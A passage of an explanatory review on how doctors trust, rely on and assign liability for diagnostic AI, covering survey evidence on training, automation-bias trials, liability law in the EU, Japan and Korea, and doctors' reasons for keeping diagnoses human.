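The psychiatrist survey by He and colleagues is weaker evidence of a link. They collected 134 responses in China in March 2025 and report that trained psychiatrists had significantly higher trust, with a median of 5 out of 5 against 4 for the untrained (p = 0.024). But the psychiatrists were rating their agreement that AI would become an important part of mental health care in the coming years. A doctor could agree with that forecast without welcoming it or being willing to depend on an AI's output.

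The comparison was also unadjusted. He and colleagues write that department heads were more likely than other psychiatrists to have had training and had more confidence in AI's future role. The difference between trained and untrained psychiatrists may therefore partly reflect rank. By one of the paper's figures, only about 10% had attended AI workshops, which would be around 13 people.

### Does training cause trust?

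None of these surveys can show that training makes doctors trust AI, because doctors who are already enthusiastic about AI may sign up for courses, and hospitals may send the staff who are going to use it.

Training and use are especially hard to separate in the French data. All 57 trained respondents used AI at least occasionally, compared with about 60% of the untrained. Bouali and colleagues adjusted the trust result for profession, research activity, sex, age and type of hospital, but not for use of AI. Some of the difference they attribute to training may come from using the tools, or from whatever led people to use them.

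They nevertheless call education "the most powerful lever" for adoption and write that training increased exposure to AI, but their data do not support claims this strong. Their planned follow-up after twelve months could show whether trust rises among people who take a course in the meantime, but not whether it would have risen without the course. To test that, researchers would need to offer training to some doctors at random and compare them with the others.

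### Why most doctors who trust AI have no training

The French result and the claim that clinicians trust AI without training can both be true. If 7.8% of doctors have training and more than twice that share (15.6%) trust AI, most of the doctors who trust it must be untrained, even if every trained doctor trusts it.

The table applies the French training rate and odds ratio to 1,000 imaginary doctors, assuming again that 40% of the untrained trust AI.

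| Doctors | Number | Trust AI | Do not trust AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 78 | 62 | 16 |
| Untrained | 922 | 369 | 553 |
| All | 1,000 | 431 | 569 |

In this example, comparing the two rows shows that trained doctors are twice as likely as untrained doctors to trust AI. But 86% of the doctors who trust AI are untrained, so someone who looked only at doctors who trust it might conclude that training was irrelevant.

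AI training is also rare outside cardiology. *Use, Concerns, and Perspectives on AI in Health Care* surveyed French health professionals and students, and only 90 of the 1,366 who answered the question (6.6%) had received AI-specific training. Most (78%) wanted training, and only 9% felt very confident about using AI.

Doctors without training still form opinions about AI from other sources. Among the Chinese psychiatrists, 108 of the 134 had learned about it from social media, 80 from discussions with colleagues and 73 from the news. He and colleagues suggest that relying on the media may lead doctors to expect too much of AI. Their trust may still be well placed if the AI is good, but a news story about a successful product does little to help a doctor decide when to doubt the AI she uses.

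### Trained doctors and bad advice

Training benefits patients only if it helps doctors accept good AI advice and reject bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan, tested how well doctors with AI training reject bad advice. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

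Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions alongside conventional references. The researchers left the suggestions unchanged for 22 doctors and inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases for the other 22. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to the journal digest NEJM Clinician.

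Without knowing which group each doctor was in, three physicians graded the doctors' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors given unchanged suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed suggestions scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged suggestions and 76.1% with flawed ones, and the adjusted gap was 18.3 points.

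These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If those errors did not affect the other three, doctors lost about 28 points per altered case. They probably still put the right diagnosis first in more than half of the altered cases, so they did not accept everything ChatGPT suggested.

Qazi and colleagues conclude that wrong AI advice causes automation bias even in doctors trained in AI. The doctors in their trial had taken a 20-hour course, and it did not make them immune to bad advice. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial did not test whether untrained doctors would have done just as well or much worse.

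The trial also had no group working without AI, which makes the size of the bias hard to judge. In the altered cases, doctors received bad advice while the other group received good advice. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore come from how much the good advice helped.

A similar trial in Pakistan suggests that this help can be large. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors trained to use language models each diagnosed up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model averaged 71.4% and those with only conventional resources averaged 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Qazi's doctors seem to have lost almost exactly that much in each altered case, so the flawed suggestions may have left them roughly where they would have been without AI. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two trials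 had different participants and average scores.

The doctors with a language model also scored 11.5 points lower than the model did alone. They would have done better by copying its answers, so their training had not taught them to make full use of good advice. Every participant had received training, so the trial measured the benefit of access to the model, not the benefit of training, although its abstract presents the results as proof of a critical need for AI education.

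A very short briefing may change even less. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, asked a workshop panel at Geneva University Hospitals how much transparency it would require before accepting AI in five situations. The panel's requirements did not change substantially after a briefing of up to 20 minutes on methods for explaining an AI's output and the limits of those methods. Only 20 to 29 people attended each workshop, and many of them were not health professionals. The study also provides little evidence about the effect of longer courses.

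A course can teach doctors what a tool is for, how to question it and which patients it tends to get wrong. It is less likely to help them catch a plausible mistake about a particular patient. A doctor who knows that ChatGPT sometimes makes mistakes still needs to know the disease well, or have time to check, to tell which of six diagnoses is wrong. This may be why very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did.

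Higher trust after a course is therefore a poor measure of the course's success. A course that made doctors more willing to accept everything an AI suggests would raise their trust scores and their relative AI reliance, but lower their relative self-reliance. A better test would be to randomly assign doctors to training or no training, give both groups a mixture of right and wrong AI advice, and measure whether the trained doctors were better at distinguishing right advice from wrong.

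## Who do doctors think should answer when an AI is wrong?

Even doctors with AI training sometimes act on an AI's mistake. If this harms a patient, many doctors in Germany, Italy and Korea want developers to take at least part of the responsibility. Survey results seem to differ sharply on how much responsibility doctors should bear, but much of the difference comes from how researchers asked the question.

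### Answers from Germany, Italy and Korea

Of the 498 German doctors whom Heinrichs and colleagues surveyed, 82.5% were concerned about liability for errors. When asked who should be responsible for a wrong diagnosis involving AI, 62.7% named physicians, 57.2% manufacturers and 36.7% hospitals. For wrong treatment decisions, 66.1% named physicians, 52.4% manufacturers and 39.2% hospitals. Few thought health insurers or patients should be responsible.

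Respondents could choose several answers. The shares for physicians and manufacturers add up to 119.9%, so at least 19.9% of the doctors named both. Heinrichs and colleagues describe the 62.7% who named physicians as doctors who would consider themselves responsible, but the question was about physicians in general, and it is easier to hold the profession responsible for its diagnoses than to accept blame for one's own.

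The German doctors also tended to disagree that there are sufficient legal and technical guidelines for medical AI. Their average agreement was 2.06 out of 5, the lowest for any of the seven statements about AI in medicine. In the later interviews, one anaesthetist wanted the law to make clear that the physician has the final say, and to settle whether the AI's opinion carries any weight of its own. Another suggested that if he includes an AI's findings in his report, the company behind the AI should share responsibility for them.

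Mache, Bernburg and colleagues (2025) interviewed 28 German primary care doctors in late 2024 for *Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*. The doctors consistently said that responsibility stays with the clinician, but some felt pressured by this because they were unsure of their legal position if an AI made a mistake. A doctor can accept responsibility for her decisions and still think it unfair to answer for a software fault she could not have detected.

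In the Italian survey, 51% of those who answered thought more than one party should be responsible for litigation over legal problems caused by AI, according to *Augmenting, Not Replacing*. (That was 96 people, which is 51% only if about 188 of the 193 respondents answered the question.) Those who chose a single party mostly named the doctors who use the AI or the companies that develop it. The most popular combinations all included the developer, and very few respondents wanted patients to share the responsibility.

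Some Italian respondents would leave an AI's recommendation out of a medical report, citing uncertain rules on legal responsibility and the need to emphasise the human's role. One respondent feared that doctors could use AI to avoid responsibility.

Korean doctors put less of the responsibility on the individual doctor. Asia Business Daily reports that in the October 2025 survey of 2,125 doctors, 35.3% chose joint responsibility for an accident, 26.9% chose the developer and 18.0% chose the doctor. Unclear legal responsibility worried 69.1% of those who had used medical AI and 76.0% of those who had not. The gap is small, though unlikely to be due to chance in samples this large. Doctors can learn how often an AI errs by using it, but that experience doesn't tell them how a court would rule after an error.

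Korean doctors most often said that clearer standards for liability and compensation would help (69.4%), followed by stricter approval (59.6%), better data quality management (51.7%) and monitoring of products after they go on sale (47.9%). The main Japanese surveys measured how worried doctors were about accountability, but not who they thought should be accountable.

### How the question changes the answer

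Of the German doctors, 62.7% named physicians as responsible, while 18.0% of the Korean doctors named the doctor. The two surveys offered different choices, so these figures do not establish that German doctors are over three times as willing to accept responsibility.

| Survey | What the question was about | How doctors could answer | Doctor | Developer or manufacturer | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
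| Germany | A wrong diagnosis involving AI | Any number of parties | 62.7% | 57.2% | No separate option |
| Italy | Litigation over problems caused by AI | Any number of parties | – | – | 51% chose several parties |
| Korea | A medical accident | Apparently one answer, with "joint responsibility" as an option | 18.0% | 26.9% | 35.3% |

A Korean doctor who thought the doctor and the developer should both answer would have chosen "joint responsibility" and not been counted in the 18.0%, while a German doctor with the same opinion would have ticked both parties and been counted in the 62.7%. If everyone who chose joint responsibility in Korea meant the doctor and the developer, then on the German questionnaire 53.3% of the Korean doctors would have named the doctor (18.0% + 35.3%) and 62.2% would have named the developer (26.9% + 35.3%), which is much closer to the German results.

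The conversion is rough because some Koreans may have wanted the developer to share responsibility with the hospital rather than the doctor, and the newspaper does not report how the remaining fifth answered. German doctors who named both parties may also have thought that one should bear most of the blame. Still, the published figures do not show a large difference between the two countries.

The Italian question's wording, "problems caused by AI", implies that the AI was at fault, which may also have steered respondents towards the developer. The question was explicitly about litigation, whereas German doctors were asked about responsibility for a diagnosis and may have been thinking of their professional duty rather than who pays damages. A doctor could reasonably accept that duty and still want the manufacturer's insurer to pay.

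### Accountability in colonoscopy

Worry about accountability varies widely even among people who do the same job. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Soleymanjahi, Rajashekar and colleagues, 2025) combined 13 surveys of specialists who examine the bowel with a camera. The surveys were about AI that finds polyps (growths that can turn into cancer) or predicts their type, and four of them covered concern about accountability for a misdiagnosis.

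| Survey | Respondents | Concerned about accountability |
|---|---|---|
| UK, October 2020 – February 2021 | 104 | 85% |
| Netherlands, April 2020 – August 2021 | 80 | 35% |
| UK, March – April 2021 | 75 | 19% |
| US, September 2021 – March 2022 | 16 | 12% |

The pooled figure was 38%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 73%, so the true share could be a small minority or a large majority. Of the 275 respondents, 132 (48%) were concerned. The pooled figure is lower because the statistical method gives small surveys almost as much weight as large ones when their results differ this much. The 16 Americans, all at one hospital, counted for nearly as much as the 104 people in the first British survey.

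Soleymanjahi and colleagues suggest that the clinical setting explains some of the difference between the surveys' results, since many respondents in the first British survey worked at referral and academic centres, while the Dutch respondents came from a variety of hospitals. They also suggest that familiarity with AI reduces concern, citing familiarity of 77% in the second British survey and 28% in the first. But these figures don't show which group knew more, because the 28% had attended formal teaching or courses on AI, while the 77% had only said that they were familiar with it.

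Soleymanjahi and colleagues also point to differences between countries' laws as a reason why surveys differ on how many doctors worry about legal trouble. Differences in law cannot explain the gap between 85% and 19%, because both surveys took place in the UK within a few months of each other.

The difference is more likely to come from the questionnaires. In the British survey where 85% worried about accountability, 84% also worried about cost and 92% about the lack of guidelines. In the American survey, 12% worried about accountability and 12% about cost. When a survey finds high concern about everything, its format may be part of the reason. For example, doctors may report more worries when asked about each one separately than when asked to pick the main ones from a list. Soleymanjahi and colleagues acknowledge that question formats and answer choices may have influenced the results.

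They also report that 23% of respondents hesitated to use AI because of medicolegal issues. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 38% for accountability, because it comes from only three of the four surveys and leaves out the one in which 85% were concerned about accountability. In the other three, concern about accountability averaged 22%, so there is no sign that doctors worried less about the law than about accountability.

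### Who answers in each case

A doctor who receives AI advice can follow it or override it, and the AI can be right or wrong. The table is based on the assumption that a wrong diagnosis harms the patient and a correct one does not.

| | The doctor follows the AI | The doctor overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | Correct diagnosis. Nobody has an error to answer for. | Wrong diagnosis. The doctor may have to answer for rejecting good advice, and so may the hospital that employs her. |
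| The AI is wrong | Wrong diagnosis. The doctor may have to answer for accepting bad advice, the developer for a defective product, and the hospital for choosing or installing it badly. | Correct diagnosis. Nobody has an error to answer for, though the doctor has spent time checking. |

A doctor who uses AI can reach a wrong diagnosis by following bad advice or by overriding good advice. She may have to answer for either error, but the developer only for the first. The shared responsibility that many doctors want would therefore help her only if she had followed bad advice. Because she does not know whether the AI is right when she decides, a doctor who thinks only of her own legal risk has some reason to follow it whenever she is unsure, since the developer might then share the blame. She might also order another test, and Mache and colleagues suggest that legal uncertainty may encourage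 such defensive practice.

Courts generally ask whether a doctor acted with reasonable care, so a wrong diagnosis does not automatically make her liable. But a record of the AI's advice could change how her decision looks afterwards. If she overrode a correct warning, the patient's lawyer can point to the moment when she could have avoided the error.

Mock-jury experiments suggest that ordinary people judge doctors partly by what the AI advised. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor's choice of treatment harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, people judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect the doctor.

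Another American experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), described a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. This supports doctors' fear that overriding a correct AI is legally risky. But judges, not juries, normally decide malpractice claims in Europe, Japan and Korea, and they may weigh the AI's advice differently.

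*Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' group, called for laws to shield physicians when an AI they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants hospitals and other organisations that require doctors to use a particular AI to answer for the harm its errors cause. Such a shield would reduce doctors' legal risk when they follow bad advice. Unless it also covered doctors who override an AI in good faith, it could give them another reason to follow advice they doubt.

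### The law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which it adopted in 2024, regulates how companies build AI and how organisations use it, but does not decide who compensates an injured patient. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most diagnostic AI sold as a medical device. Three of its articles matter most to doctors:

- **Article 14** requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and override their output.
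- **Article 26** requires "deployers", such as hospitals, to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- **Article 4** requires organisations to make sure that staff who work with AI know enough about it.

Article 4 took effect in February 2025. The Act set the high-risk duties to start in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest, according to the summary of foreign law in *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). On either timetable, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind the makers and users of diagnostic AI in medical devices as of December 2026.

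*Augmenting, Not Replacing* reports that about half of the Italian respondents did not know the AI Act and that 38% had attended at least one course on medical AI. Their hospitals had organised fewer than half of these courses. The paper treats this as contrary to Article 4 of the Act, but the survey took place in 2024, before the duty applied, so the figures show how much hospitals still had to do rather than a breach of the law.

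Human oversight fits most doctors' insistence on having the final say, but it does less to ease their worry about liability. If the law requires a hospital to assign a trained person to oversee an AI, and that person accepts a wrong diagnosis, the hospital and the developer can both point out that the overseer had the power to reject it.

The revised Product Liability Directive comes closer to what the surveyed doctors ask for. In Germany, 57.2% of them would hold manufacturers responsible for a wrong diagnosis. The directive makes clear that software counts as a product, so a patient can claim compensation from the maker of a defective AI without proving that the maker was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and the new rules will apply only to products that go on the market after that date.

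An AI can give a wrong answer without being defective. Suppose a maker states that its tool misses 5 in every 100 collapsed lungs, and trials confirm this. When the tool misses a patient's collapsed lung, it may still be working as promised. A court could find that the maker owes nothing, leaving the patient to claim against the doctor or the hospital.

Those claims depend on national law. *Augmenting, Not Replacing* gives examples of malpractice by users of AI, including failing to exercise clinical judgment, ignoring clear alarms and entering improper data. A doctor can therefore be at fault both for accepting an AI's output without thinking and for ignoring its warning.

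The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to harmonise some of the rules for fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025. National rules can therefore still differ. Italian doctors, for example, remain subject to Italy's law on professional responsibility. This leaves doctors with the legal uncertainty they complain about, but the directive might not have reassured them, because it would have made it easier for patients to prove claims against users of AI as well as its makers.

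German doctors complained about missing guidelines in 2021 and early 2022, so they were not judging any of these laws. The AI Act and the revised directive have since filled part of the gap by setting out what developers and hospitals must do. Neither settles how a court should divide blame between a doctor who accepted a wrong diagnosis and the company whose software produced it.

### The law in Japan

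Japan's health ministry gave a simpler answer in a notice dated 19 December 2018, *On the Relationship Between Programs That Use AI to Support Diagnosis and Treatment and Article 17 of the Medical Practitioners' Act*. A doctor who uses such a program is still the one who diagnoses and treats, and is responsible for the final decision. Article 17 allows only doctors to practise medicine, so the notice makes clear who may diagnose, but not how a doctor, a hospital and a manufacturer should divide the cost of an error.

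The ministry attached to the notice a summary of a government-funded study, which concluded that AI can be wrong and that doctors should be responsible for care that uses it, provided they are first properly educated about AI. The notice repeats that doctors are responsible but leaves out the condition about education. Nearly seven years later, Japanese doctors still rated their own knowledge of medical AI below the middle of the scale.

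The Japanese surveys offer a rough test of whether the ministry's notice reassured doctors. Tamori and colleagues surveyed doctors a few weeks before the ministry issued it, and doctors were about as concerned about accountability in 2025. If they had mainly wanted a clear rule, their concern should have fallen noticeably. The test is weak because the questionnaire described an AI that needs no doctor, and many respondents may not have known about the notice. But a clear rule may also worry doctors if it makes them responsible.

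In *Clinical Issues and Bioethics Concerning AI*, a report that a Japan Medical Association committee (2026) submitted in April 2026, contributor Toshihiko Sato argues that doctors should make the final judgment on a definitive diagnosis and take responsibility for it. Sato, who runs a company that develops AI for clinics, points out that an AI that is right 98% of the time would still make 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions.

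In the same report, the radiologist Masahiro Jinzaki objects to leaving the final decision to any doctor who uses the tool. He argues that only a specialist can judge whether an image-reading AI is right, but specialists need it least in their own field. A non-specialist may accept a false alarm and order unnecessary tests. The 2018 notice makes no exception for non-specialists, so they are responsible for judgments they may be unable to check.

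Japan's economy ministry (METI) addressed compensation more directly in guidance published on 9 April 2026. METI acknowledges that the lack of court precedents and of an agreed interpretation of the law has discouraged people from developing and adopting AI. The guidance explains how courts might apply existing law and creates no new rules. Under existing law, a person is negligent if they could have foreseen the damage and failed in a duty to avoid it. The guidance also distinguishes AI that assists people from AI that people depend on in place of human judgment.

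The guidance contains seven hypothetical cases, including AI that plans delivery routes, assists with legal services and inspects products, but none is medical. A hospital's lawyer could argue by analogy from the legal services case, where a professional also uses AI to help a client. But the guidance does not bind the courts, and it does not cover cases where the developer, provider and business user are three separate entities. This could happen in medicine if one company develops a model, another builds it into diagnostic software and a hospital uses it.

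Japan's general AI law adds little on liability. The law has been fully in force since September 2025, but it contains no penalties, and only one of its 28 articles is substantially addressed to companies (One Asia Lawyers Group, 2026, *Japan's AI Legislation*). The government relies on guidelines instead. In March 2026 the health ministry asked a hospital association to tell its members about the main guideline, which encourages voluntary efforts to develop and use AI properly. Japanese doctors thus have a clear rule about their own responsibility, but little guidance on when the maker of a faulty AI would have to share it.

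### The law in Korea

Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, three months after the large survey of Korean doctors. It places extra duties on businesses that supply "high-impact" AI, which includes AI in medical devices. These businesses must manage risks, arrange for human supervision, keep safety documents and, as far as technically possible, explain the main criteria behind the AI's results.

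These duties partly meet the doctors' wish for better quality control. An explanation of the AI's criteria might also help a doctor show that she had a good reason to follow or override it. But the Act does not specify how a doctor, a hospital and a developer should share compensation after a misdiagnosis, so patients must still rely on Korea's general rules on negligence and defective products. The surveyed doctors most wanted clearer standards for liability and compensation, and the Act alone is unlikely to ease their concern much.

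## Why do doctors want a human to make the diagnosis?

Even if the law specified who pays for a wrong diagnosis, many doctors would still want a human to make it. Some object that AI oversimplifies the patient. Others want to keep the decision for themselves, talk the case over with a colleague or protect their relationship with the patient. Better software could address some of these objections, but others have little to do with accuracy.

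### What doctors mean by oversimplification

Some doctors want a human to make the diagnosis because they think AI lacks information that doctors have. Negash, Gundlack and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ attitudes and acceptance towards artificial intelligence in medical care*, held eight group discussions with 39 German GPs and hospital doctors between June 2022 and January 2023. One GP said that AI can't grasp the social and economic problems a patient is dealing with. For example, a GP may know that a man with stomach pains has just lost his job, even if it isn't in his record. *Augmenting, Not Replacing* lists other information that doctors weigh and an AI may lack, such as how the patient behaves, what relatives say, and data that developers could not use for privacy reasons.

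Other doctors doubt that AI copes with unusual or ambiguous cases. For *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues interviewed 11 Belgian radiologists, urologists and radiation oncologists in late 2025. Seven of them had used AI in their practice. One radiologist complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know". The doctors thought AI would be most valuable in the "gray zones" of diagnosis, but they also had the least confidence in it there.

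Some doctors also complain that AI treats each patient as an average. "One patient is not the same as another," said a urologist in the Belgian study, who mentioned age, other illnesses and psychology. German doctors made the same point about a different kind of AI. For *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) asked 200 anaesthetists and 200 specialists in internal medicine about an imaginary program that predicts which treatment an unconscious patient would want. Asked about its risks, 146 of the doctors wrote about dehumanisation, 55 about overreliance and 46 about wrong predictions. One feared that such programs would show only "the peak of the Gaussian distribution", meaning the typical patient. The program makes no diagnosis, so these figures don't show how many doctors have the same worry about diagnostic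 AI.

Finally, some of the Italian respondents objected that AI has no moral duty to the patient. Unlike the other complaints, this one would remain even if AI never made a mistake.

The complaint about averages is weaker than it sounds, because a model can use a patient's age and other illnesses to compare her with similar patients, much as an experienced doctor does from memory. The comparison goes wrong when two patients differ in a way the data do not record, which is the complaint about missing information again.

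Patients' preferences are harder for a program to judge, because two patients with identical records may want opposite things. One of the German doctors also pointed out that irrational decisions are sometimes legitimate. But when patients can't say what they want, the usual alternative to a program is a relative's guess, and Benzinger and colleagues cite evidence that relatives often guess wrong.

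### How a model comes to oversimplify

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested an American AI for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on past patients and then with doctors. The AI recommends treatment rather than diagnosing, but the study directly tests whether AI does worse in complex cases and whether doctors do better.

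The model searches old hospital records for the 100 cases most like the current patient. It groups them by the treatment given over the next four hours and recommends the one with the lowest rate of death in hospital. The 12 possible treatments combine four options for fluids with three for vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

Such a model can go wrong when it lacks relevant information. The researchers' written cases included findings from physical examinations and scans that the model did not use. Two patients with the same chart may look different at the bedside. Missing information can also make a treatment look safer than it is. For example, doctors tend to stop drugs when patients seem to be recovering, so few of those patients die. If the records omit the signs of recovery that the doctors saw, stopping the drugs may appear to have saved the patients.

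Coarse labels also limit what an AI can recommend or diagnose. A doctor may want to give a little fluid and start a vasopressor only if the fluid doesn't work. None of the model's 12 treatments was conditional in this way, so the model could not recommend such a plan even when it was the best choice. Similarly, a diagnostic AI can't tell a doctor which kind of pneumonia a patient has if its developers labelled every training image only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia".

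Models have little data to learn from in rare cases. If 100 similar patients are split among 12 treatments, each treatment has about eight patients on average. If only four received a particular treatment, one more death among them would raise its estimated death rate by 25 percentage points. Even the 100 patients most similar to a very unusual patient may not be much like her.

A model's overall accuracy can hide all of this. Suppose an AI reads 80 simple cases and 20 complex ones. It gets 95% of the simple cases right (76) and 70% of the complex ones (14), so its overall accuracy is 90%. The table compares it with two imaginary doctors.

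| | Right in simple cases (of 80) | Right in complex cases (of 20) | Right overall (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 76 (95%) | 14 (70%) | 90 |
| Doctor A | 72 (90%) | 16 (80%) | 88 |
| Doctor B | 72 (90%) | 12 (60%) | 84 |

The AI is more accurate overall than either doctor. It does much worse in complex cases than in simple ones, but only Doctor A is right to trust her own judgment over the AI's in those cases. The AI's 90% accuracy also depends on the share of complex cases. At a specialist hospital where 60 of every 100 cases are complex, the same AI would be right in only 80 (38 simple and 42 complex).

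### Complex cases of sepsis

Sivaraman and colleagues first compared the model's recommendations with the treatment that 6,928 past patients had received. Overall, the recommendations scored significantly higher than the doctors' decisions on a measure that mostly reflects whether patients survived.

The researchers then defined complex cases in four ways. The model's advantage over the doctors shrank significantly for two of the resulting groups: patients whose plausible treatments differed widely, and patients with abnormal results in at least five areas, such as the heart, kidneys and liver. In both groups the model scored lower than the doctors, though the gap could be due to chance. The model's advantage was no smaller among the most severely ill patients, which suggests that it shrank because of complexity rather than severity.

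Between October and December 2025, 228 American critical care physicians took part in an experiment with six complex cases. Each physician chose treatments for four to six of the cases, one without help and the rest with AI advice. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three forms of advice. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment for each case without seeing the AI's output, and the researchers counted a decision as optimal if it matched a top-rated treatment.

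| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The unaided physicians missed the best treatment more than half the time, although 92% of participants had worked in intensive care for at least five years. None of the three forms of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice. The single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077), and it led to significantly better decisions than the list of options to avoid.

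Physicians who saw one recommended treatment did far better than they would have by always following it. When the recommendation was poor, many seem to have chosen a similar treatment, for instance by accepting the advice on fluids but changing the vasopressors. In one case, seeing the recommendation raised the share of physicians who chose a conditional plan by 24 percentage points. The model's labels were too coarse to include such plans, so the physicians added the condition themselves.

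They did not correct all the bad advice, however. The share who chose exactly what the model recommended rose from 8.0% without the advice to 26.8% with it, and it rose about as much for poor recommendations as for good ones.

These results support only part of the complaint about oversimplification. The model did worse in complex cases, and unaided physicians beat it on the six complex cases in the experiment. But the physicians also did badly, and doctors who want a human to handle difficult cases tend to assume the human will get them right.

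The comparison may also make the physicians look better than they were, because they were judged by the opinion of five other doctors and not by whether patients lived. Those experts also found the cases hard, and their ratings for 28 of the 88 treatments were so far apart that they had to discuss them before agreeing on a score.

### Keeping the decision

Many doctors want to decide for themselves, however accurate the AI is. The German doctors in the group discussions wanted to adopt AI at their own pace, and one GP said that using it must be voluntary. Yet Negash and colleagues report that most participants also favoured mandatory use in all practices and hospitals, to make care more uniform. Both wishes can be met only if every practice and hospital must have the software but each doctor may ignore it. Most of these doctors had little or no experience of AI at work, so they may not have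 had to choose between the two.

One hospital doctor in the same study disagreed, and said that AI is useful partly because it produces findings a doctor would not have reached alone, so anyone unwilling to accept such findings has no reason to use it.

Some doctors want to keep making diagnoses so that they don't lose the ability. A Belgian radiologist doubted that young colleagues who learn with the software know as much as those who learned without it, and expected them to struggle if it were taken away. An Italian respondent feared that reliance on AI would slowly lead to "learning failure". These are predictions by experienced doctors about other people, and neither study measured anyone's skill.

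Keeping full control can also reduce the benefit of AI. One of the Belgian radiologists said AI saved no time because the radiologists still looked at the scans exactly as before. Another thought the software was not worth the money if radiologists had to supervise everything and remain responsible.

### Asking a colleague

Doctors may also want a second opinion from a person. Benzinger and colleagues surveyed German doctors, who thought more highly of clinical ethics services than of the imaginary program. In these services, trained staff help to talk through difficult decisions. About 82% of the doctors had access to such a service, and 92% of those without one wanted it.

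One doctor said a program would not replace an ethics discussion, in which the treatment team and the relatives pause, put aside pressures of time and money, and ask whether what they are doing is good and whether the patient would want it. Part of the benefit comes from the conversation itself, and a program that went straight to the right answer would not provide that part.

When making a diagnosis, a human colleague can ask about something the doctor forgot to mention, examine the patient, or admit to being unsure. She can also explain her reasoning, and more than 70% of the German doctors fully agreed that they would want to retrace the program's steps.

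The comparison was not quite fair, because many of the doctors had used an ethics service and none had used the program. They saw benefits in the program as well as risks, with 122 mentioning faster decisions and 88 mentioning greater objectivity. Doctors who found ethical decisions more stressful were slightly more favourable to both the program and the ethics services (a correlation of 0.10 for each). A doctor can therefore want both a colleague's opinion and an AI's, and wanting a colleague's opinion does not show that a doctor would follow a colleague's advice more readily than the same advice from a machine.

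### Protecting the relationship with the patient

Some of the German doctors feared that AI would leave them less time for patients, and one hospital doctor expected to focus more on technology and less on the patient. Others thought their relationship with patients would hardly change, since patients often don't notice which tools a doctor uses. The doctors broadly agreed that AI cannot replace the human connection, and most were sceptical about using it for psychotherapy or hands-on care.

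Some prostate cancers grow so slowly that monitoring them is safer than treating them. A Belgian urologist described having to explain to a man that he has cancer and that his doctors will not treat it. The man may well accept this from a doctor he trusts, but be alarmed to read it on a screen.

The Belgian doctors also saw themselves as a filter between the software and the patient. One radiologist said that AI would probably detect every cancer but that not everything it highlights is cancer. Several worried that patients who saw the unfiltered results would become anxious and have unnecessary procedures.

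In *Triadic relations in healthcare*, a survey about generative AI and empathy, most physicians (71.8%) wanted the AI mainly to assist them and not to deal with patients directly. More physicians disagreed (41.4%) than agreed (25.9%) that it can convey empathy.

All this is a good argument for having a human talk to the patient, but a weaker one for having a human read the scan. A doctor can kindly and clearly explain a diagnosis that an AI made. She will find it harder if the patient asks why the doctors are so sure and she has only the AI's answer. Patients may not separate explaining from diagnosing as clearly, and most of them also want a physician to have the final say.

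### What colleagues think

A doctor may also insist on making the diagnosis because relying on AI would look bad. An American experiment has tested this, but no comparable one from Europe, Japan or Korea has. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, about two-thirds of them fully qualified physicians, each read one of three versions of a story about a physician treating a patient with diabetes.

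The clinicians rated the physician's clinical skill at 5.93 out of 7 on average when the story did not mention AI. The rating fell to 3.79 when the physician used generative AI as the main tool for the decision, and to 4.99 when the physician used it only to check a decision. Presenting the AI as a check reduced the drop by just over half. Ratings of the physician's overall competence followed almost the same pattern.

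These clinicians considered generative AI mildly helpful, but they thought less of a physician for using it. They rated its usefulness for accurate assessments at 4.30 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint, and rated a version customised for their own institution at 4.96.

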